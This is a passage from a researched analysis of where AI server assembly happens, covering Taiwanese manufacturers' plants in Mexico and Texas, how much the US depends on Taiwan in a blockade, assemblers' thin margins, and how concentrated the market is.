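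The true figure for Mexico is much lower, since plants there also import chips, boards and other parts. Mexico News Daily's *How Taiwanese imports are fueling Mexico’s record tech exports* (2026) collects several figures that allow larger deductions:

| What to subtract from the $82.9 billion | What is left |
|---|---|
| Servers from Taiwan ($28.4 billion) | $54.5 billion |
| All goods from Taiwan ($43.9 billion) | $39.0 billion |
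| All imported inputs, at the Swiss bank UBS's estimate of over 95% | Less than $4.2 billion |

None of these properly measures Mexico's contribution. Some imports from Taiwan have nothing to do with servers, and some servers may stay in Mexico or wait in a warehouse until the next quarter. The UBS estimate is for computers and electronics in general, though it roughly agrees with one from Fernando Alba, an economic official in the state of Chihuahua, who told the Financial Times that Mexico could realistically aspire to 3–7% local content in each server. On $82.9 billion of exports, that would be $2.5–5.8 billion.

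Chips make up as much as 87% of the value of servers in AI data centers, according to CSIS, so assembly adds little to the price wherever it happens. Mexican plants could therefore do much of the assembly while adding only a small share of the value. Taiwan's export figures are also an unreliable measure of assembly, because they include the value of memory and other parts from abroad.

Mexico's exports also include the output of non-Taiwanese companies. Canadian and Singaporean firms have invested in AI server plants there, according to El Financiero's *Lo que no sabías sobre la industria de ensamblaje de servidores* (2026). Mexico News Daily wrongly lists Flex among the Taiwanese manufacturers.

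### Which country does which stage

In September 2026, MIC's Edward Lin described how Taiwanese manufacturers now divide the work between countries. According to the Taipei Times, he gave each location a main role:

| Location | Main work |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | New platform design, prototypes and validation; still the main base for AI servers |
| Vietnam | Compute trays at L6 |
| Thailand and Malaysia | Higher-end system assembly |
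| Mexico | Complete servers and trays (L10) |
| United States | Racks (L11), configuration and delivery |

The Taipei Times also reports Lin as saying that Taiwan would keep making graphics processing units. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts* (2026) gives this as "GPU board production", which makes more sense for server manufacturers. These boards are compact and valuable, so they are easy to ship to a plant near the customer. Full racks are heavy and awkward to ship, which is why Lin expects L10 and L11 work to leave Taiwan first. L6 could follow as overseas plants gain experience, but only if their parts suppliers move too.

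The division is less strict than the table suggests. Pegatron assembles racks through L11 in Mexico, using trays from Taiwan rather than Vietnam. China still has a role, but Lee (2026) reports in *Taiwan AI server supply chain expands China footprint* that new investment there by Taiwan's AI server suppliers is mostly in components.

Lin does not expect this to hollow out Taiwan's industry, because demand is growing fast enough for production to rise both there and abroad. Output figures so far support his view. Taiwan's output of computers, electronics and optical products, a category that AI servers dominate, was 132% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to t.media (2026). Taiwan's share of production by location could still be falling if output at overseas plants is growing even faster.

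### Plants in Mexico and Texas

Most of the Mexican plants are established sites that are expanding. Taiwanese companies have spent more than $1.6 billion on factories in Mexico since 2020, according to the Financial Times. The new Texas plants are at an earlier stage. Kelly, in *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, counts $5.3 billion in planned Taiwanese investment in the state announced in 2025, and warns that such projects sometimes end up smaller or later than promised.

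| Company | Mexico | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Running in Chihuahua; very large plant near Guadalajara announced in 2024 | AI server production announced in 2025 |
| Wistron | Running in the north | Plant open |
| Wiwynn | Running in Ciudad Juárez | $150 million plant near El Paso announced in June 2025 |
| Inventec | Running in Ciudad Juárez; another $450 million announced in August 2026 | First US plant announced in 2025 |
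| Pegatron | Running in Ciudad Juárez, reportedly with five plants | First US plant announced in 2025 |
| Quanta | Sources conflict | No plan in Kelly's account |

Kelly writes that Quanta has announced large investments in Monterrey, partly for AI servers. In April 2025, however, DIGITIMES called Quanta the only one of Taiwan's four major manufacturers without a plant in Mexico. Quanta may have announced the investments before it had a server plant running there.

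Foxconn's Guadalajara project shows why announcements are a poor measure of capacity. The company planned to open a $900 million plant there by early 2026, which would be the world's largest assembly site for Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to CRN's *Nvidia’s Mexico-Made AI Servers Likely Exempt From US Tariffs*. In April 2026, Foxconn said it was building one of the world's largest AI server factories near the city, according to Mexico News Daily. If this is the same plant, it missed its planned opening date.

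Most of the new American server plants were not due to start production until 2026, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Scaling Servers Report*. Wistron's Texas plant is open, but the investment totals for the state do not show how many racks any of the plants can build. Texas will also depend on Mexican factories for some time. Kelly expects Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron to be able to supply their Texas operations from their plants in northern Mexico, which use trays and parts from Asia.

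## Does server assembly add to the dependency on Taiwan?

For now, server assembly adds little to the dependency on Taiwan that chips already create. If a blockade cut off Taiwan's chips, assembly lines everywhere would soon run out of them, so losing the lines in Taiwan as well would make little difference. Assembly would matter more if buyers could get finished chips from stockpiles or American factories but still needed boards and trays from Taiwan. American factories are unlikely to make that possible before 2028.

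### The argument that chip factories are not enough

*Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by Benard and Feith (2026), argues that the US can't end its dependency on Taiwan by building chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips and has opened a factory in Arizona. But an AI system also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, and then testing, module assembly and "server-level integration". Benard and Feith think reproducing all of this outside Taiwan could take decades.

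Their evidence is mostly about packaging. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but such wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. They mention server assembly only as an item in a list, so other evidence is needed to show that it adds to the dependency.

In 2024, Tom's Hardware called it "concerning" that, by Taiwan's economy ministry's figures, American brands relied entirely on Taiwanese manufacturers for AI servers. *There's a Whole Lot of Taiwanese AI Winners Not Called TSMC*, from the newsletter Culpium, points out that Nvidia makes nothing itself and relies on mostly Taiwanese companies for everything from chips to final assembly. However, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued in 2025 that Washington sees TSMC as a strategic asset and that Foxconn, while valuable, "does not hold the same weight".

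### The island and the companies

A blockade, war or earthquake would threaten factories in Taiwan, so the share of AI servers assembled there is a better guide to that risk than the share assembled by Taiwanese companies. A Foxconn plant in Texas could keep running while Taiwan was cut off, at least until it ran out of parts or needed engineers from head office. It would probably have less trouble building its existing servers than new ones, because the manufacturers design and validate new platforms in Taiwan.

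Measures of a company's dependence on Taiwan vary with whether they count suppliers by headquarters or by location. *Big Tech in Taiwan* (Bresnick, 2025) found that about a third of Microsoft's top 100 production suppliers have their headquarters in Taiwan or belong to companies that do. The figure for Amazon counts suppliers located in Taiwan, which are 41 of 2,296, or less than 2%. These figures can't show which company is more exposed, because they count a supplier of screws the same as a supplier of servers.

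Production can also depend on Taiwan even when it is spread across many countries. Nvidia says that more than 350 factories in 30 countries help make its Vera Rubin systems, and that more than a million rack components for those systems come together at 25 factory sites in Taiwan. A plant in Mexico that can assemble a rack may still have to wait for a part from one of those sites.

### What a blockade would stop

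A conflict over Taiwan would do enormous damage even if it didn't affect server assembly. Insurance Journal (2026) published an estimate that a war would cut American GDP by 6.6% and China's by 11% in the first year. It put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, while Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) put it at about 90%. The two probably define "advanced" differently, but losing either share would cause a severe shortage.

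The scarcest input limits how many racks manufacturers can finish. The table below uses invented numbers for a world that normally builds 100 racks a month. It assumes that a blockade has cut off everything from Taiwan and that plants elsewhere can make boards and trays for 40 racks.

| Source of chips during the blockade | Racks the chips could fill | Racks finished | Racks lost for lack of boards and trays |
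|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stockpile | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| American factories, including packaging | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Assembly capacity makes no difference if there are no chips, and the plants outside Taiwan can handle all the work if there is only a small stockpile. Losing Taiwan's assembly plants reduces world output, by 20 racks a month, only when the supply of chips exceeds what the plants elsewhere can build. If those plants could make boards and trays for only 10 racks, the loss would be 20 racks in the stockpile case and 50 in the American case.

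Large stockpiles of GPUs are unlikely because the chips are expensive. Morgan Stanley's *Analysis of Rubin rack BOM, component content, and ODM value-added* (2026) puts the GPUs in one Vera Rubin rack at $3.96 million, so a reserve for 1,000 racks would cost almost $4 billion. The chips would also lose value when Nvidia released a better generation. A company that wanted a reserve could reduce its dependence on assembly by storing finished boards or trays instead of loose chips.

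Arizona can't yet provide the chips for the last row of the table, because its wafers couldn't be packaged if a blockade began today. The packaging company Amkor plans a campus there, but Benard and Feith say production isn't expected until 2028. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) says the US is unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

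US dependency on Taiwan for server assembly could grow as its dependency on Taiwan for chips shrinks. If the US made and packaged its own AI chips but still relied on Taiwan for boards and trays, a blockade of Taiwan could still hold up its servers.

### How quickly assembly can move

Manufacturers can move assembly much faster than chipmaking. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and began making advanced chips there in early 2025. The Stimson Center reports that one of six planned factories was operating by May 2026. According to Kelly's figures, the planned cost rose from $12 billion to $165 billion over the same period.

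Server plants are cheaper and take less time to build. Wistron has already opened the Texas plant it announced in 2025. Foxconn planned to build its Guadalajara plant in about a year and a half, although that project appears to have run late. Inventec, Pegatron and Wiwynn have opened or expanded plants in Ciudad Juárez over about three years, with announced investments of $75 million to $250 million.

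A plant may take months after opening to reach full output, and companies rarely publish the date when it does. Trade figures suggest that output can rise quickly. According to Kelly, Mexico's exports of computers, mostly servers and their components, more than doubled in 2025 to over $85 billion. But some of that growth came from higher prices, and the manufacturers already had factories and staff in the country. The Diplomat's *Taiwan Is Rewiring North America's AI Hardware Chain* (2025) describes them adding Mexican lines quickly while preparing "mirror" capacity in the US as a hedge against policy changes.

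Chipmaking is harder to move because it depends on specialised equipment and many experienced workers. CSIS's *Silicon Island*, a paper that Taiwan's representative office in Washington funded, describes how chip companies cluster near their suppliers. Spare parts and repair staff are close by, so a factory loses less time when a machine fails. Taiwan's government has also pressed TSMC to keep most of its advanced production at home.

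Even a year is a long time in a blockade, so plants already running outside Taiwan would matter far more than any that companies could start building after the crisis began. Those plants would also need GPU boards, which are likely to be assembled in Taiwan for now. Foxconn's Guadalajara plant could reduce that dependence if it assembles GB200 boards rather than only the servers that contain them.

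Capacity in Taiwan is growing too. In October 2026, the economy ministry said MiTAC's server business had received approval to invest NT$12.62 billion (US$388 million) in high-end production there, according to Focus Taiwan's *MiTAC Computing to invest NT$12.62B in Taiwan server manufacturing* (2026).

### Who can build the newest trays?

The Vera Rubin tray may be harder for new manufacturers to build than the rack around it. Nvidia has replaced many of the cables inside the tray with circuit boards and connectors, so machines can do more of the assembly. stock-llm-wiki's *VR200 BOM拆解與ODM格局* (2026), a set of online investment notes, cites SemiAnalysis's finding that only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can do this automated assembly on their own. Most ODMs can do the final rack assembly.

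Nvidia lists many more companies in full production of Vera Rubin systems, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. Both accounts could be right if those companies get their trays from the three Taiwanese firms. Counting the brands that sell Vera Rubin racks would then make the supply look more diverse than it is.

Nvidia may have encouraged this concentration. Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* described an unofficial report that Nvidia would supply its partners with complete, tested Vera Rubin trays, which would leave them with racks, power, cooling and final tests. The article estimated that a tray accounts for about 90% of a server's cost. Nvidia would still need someone to build the trays. According to TrendForce, Wistron told an analyst who asked about the change that it was still doing the work and expected no major impact.

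Few companies are qualified to make the trays, so server assembly depends mainly on those companies. It depends on Taiwan itself only if their automated lines are there. Foxconn and Wistron could install such lines in Texas or Mexico, where a blockade of Taiwan would not directly stop them. But if the lines in Taiwan closed, Dell or Supermicro could not take over immediately, because they would first have to learn to build the trays.

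### Thin margins and bargaining power

Morgan Stanley estimates that cloud providers will pay an ODM about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack. Only about $150,000 of that is the ODM's own contribution, which the bank calls value-added.

| Per rack | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $3,994,551 | $7,803,148 | +95% |
| GPUs | $2,520,000 | $3,960,000 | +57% |
| Memory | $373,939 | $2,001,600 | +435% |
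| ODM value-added | $108,213 | $149,646 | +38% |
| Implied ODM gross margin | 2.7% | 1.9% | −0.8 points |

This margin could discourage new competitors. An ODM that buys all the parts has to spend about $7.65 million on components per rack to earn $150,000, before paying for research and management. For 1,000 racks, it would need $7.65 billion of parts. If it ruined one rack and had to bear the full cost, the loss would equal the value added from 52 others.

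The margin understates how profitable the business is, because most of the price is for parts that the ODM passes on to the customer. The bank expects 2026 returns on equity of 11% at Foxconn, 16% at Wistron, 34% at Quanta and 46% at Wiwynn. These figures cover each company's whole business, and debt can raise them, but they don't suggest that building servers is unprofitable. The need for cash and experience is probably a bigger obstacle to new competitors than low profits.

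Assemblers may also need less cash. Foxconn and Quanta have told investors about a move towards consignment, in which the customer pays for some of the parts. In one scenario Morgan Stanley considers, cloud providers buy some of the memory directly. The ODM's price then drops to about $6.7 million and its margin rises to about 2.2%, though its profit in dollars stays the same. Consignment would help the Taiwanese firms, but it would also make it easier for smaller rivals to win orders.

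The ODMs seem to have little power over prices. Nvidia designs the main boards and can decide who builds them, while the cloud providers place huge orders and can divide them between Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. The price of a rack nearly doubles from one generation to the next, but the ODM's part of it rises by only 38%. The bank still thinks that part will grow because there are more modules to assemble and test, whereas investors had expected it to shrink as Nvidia standardised the tray. Wistron's technology chief, David Shen, also said that server makers now have to combine computing, cooling, power and networking, according to the Taipei Times. That would make a builder harder to replace, though Wistron has an interest in saying so.

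An assembler can be hard to replace even if it has little power over prices. Akimitsu (2026) explains why in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on the AI supply chain. When the price of an input rises slightly, the cost of the final product rises in proportion to that input's share of the cost. Assembly is about 1.9% of a Vera Rubin rack's price, so a 10% increase in what the ODM charges would add only about 0.2% to the rack's price. But if a customer can't get the rack assembled, they can't get a rack at all.

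Moving assembly out of Taiwan is affordable because the ODM's charge is a small share of a rack's cost. Even if the move doubled that charge, the rack would cost only 1.9% more, which cloud providers could easily pay for safer supply. It would be harder to find qualified builders and get the parts to them.

### How concentrated is assembly?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures concentration by adding the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

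In the April 2026 counts from Kao and colleagues, Foxconn built 44.6% of Nvidia's racks, Quanta 25.3% and Wistron about 16.3%. Squaring these shares and adding them gives a concentration score of about 2,900. The score could be as high as 3,100 if a single company built all the remaining racks.

The table compares this score with values from Akimitsu. The last column shows how many equal firms or countries would produce the same score.

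| Market | Shares grouped by | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Firm | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Firm | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Nvidia racks | Firm | About 2,900 | 3.4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firm | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia racks | Home country | At least 7,400 | 1.4 or fewer |
| Advanced packaging | Firm | 8,100 | 1.2 |

Nvidia rack assembly is concentrated in fewer firms than chip-design software, but in more firms than high-bandwidth memory. The comparison is rough because the rack counts cover one product in one month, and Wistron's figure counts trays. For AI servers more broadly, KGI's 2025 revenue forecasts for eight Taiwanese and North American builders give a concentration score of about 2,400.

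The index treats Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as independent alternatives. They are alternatives if Foxconn has a strike or raises its prices, but much less so if a crisis in Taiwan affects all three head offices at once. Treating them as one supplier, with 86% of the racks, raises the index to at least 7,400. Akimitsu finds an even wider gap among developers of frontier AI models, where the index is about 500 by firm and over 5,000 by country.

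Neither score for Nvidia's racks reflects where the factories are. If Foxconn moved all its production from Taiwan to Texas, both scores would stay the same, although a blockade of Taiwan would then do much less damage. Grouping American server imports by the country that shipped them gives a score of at least 3,700 for early 2026, with Taiwan at 46% and Mexico at 40%. That score still understates the dependence on Taiwan, because some of Mexico's racks contain trays made there.
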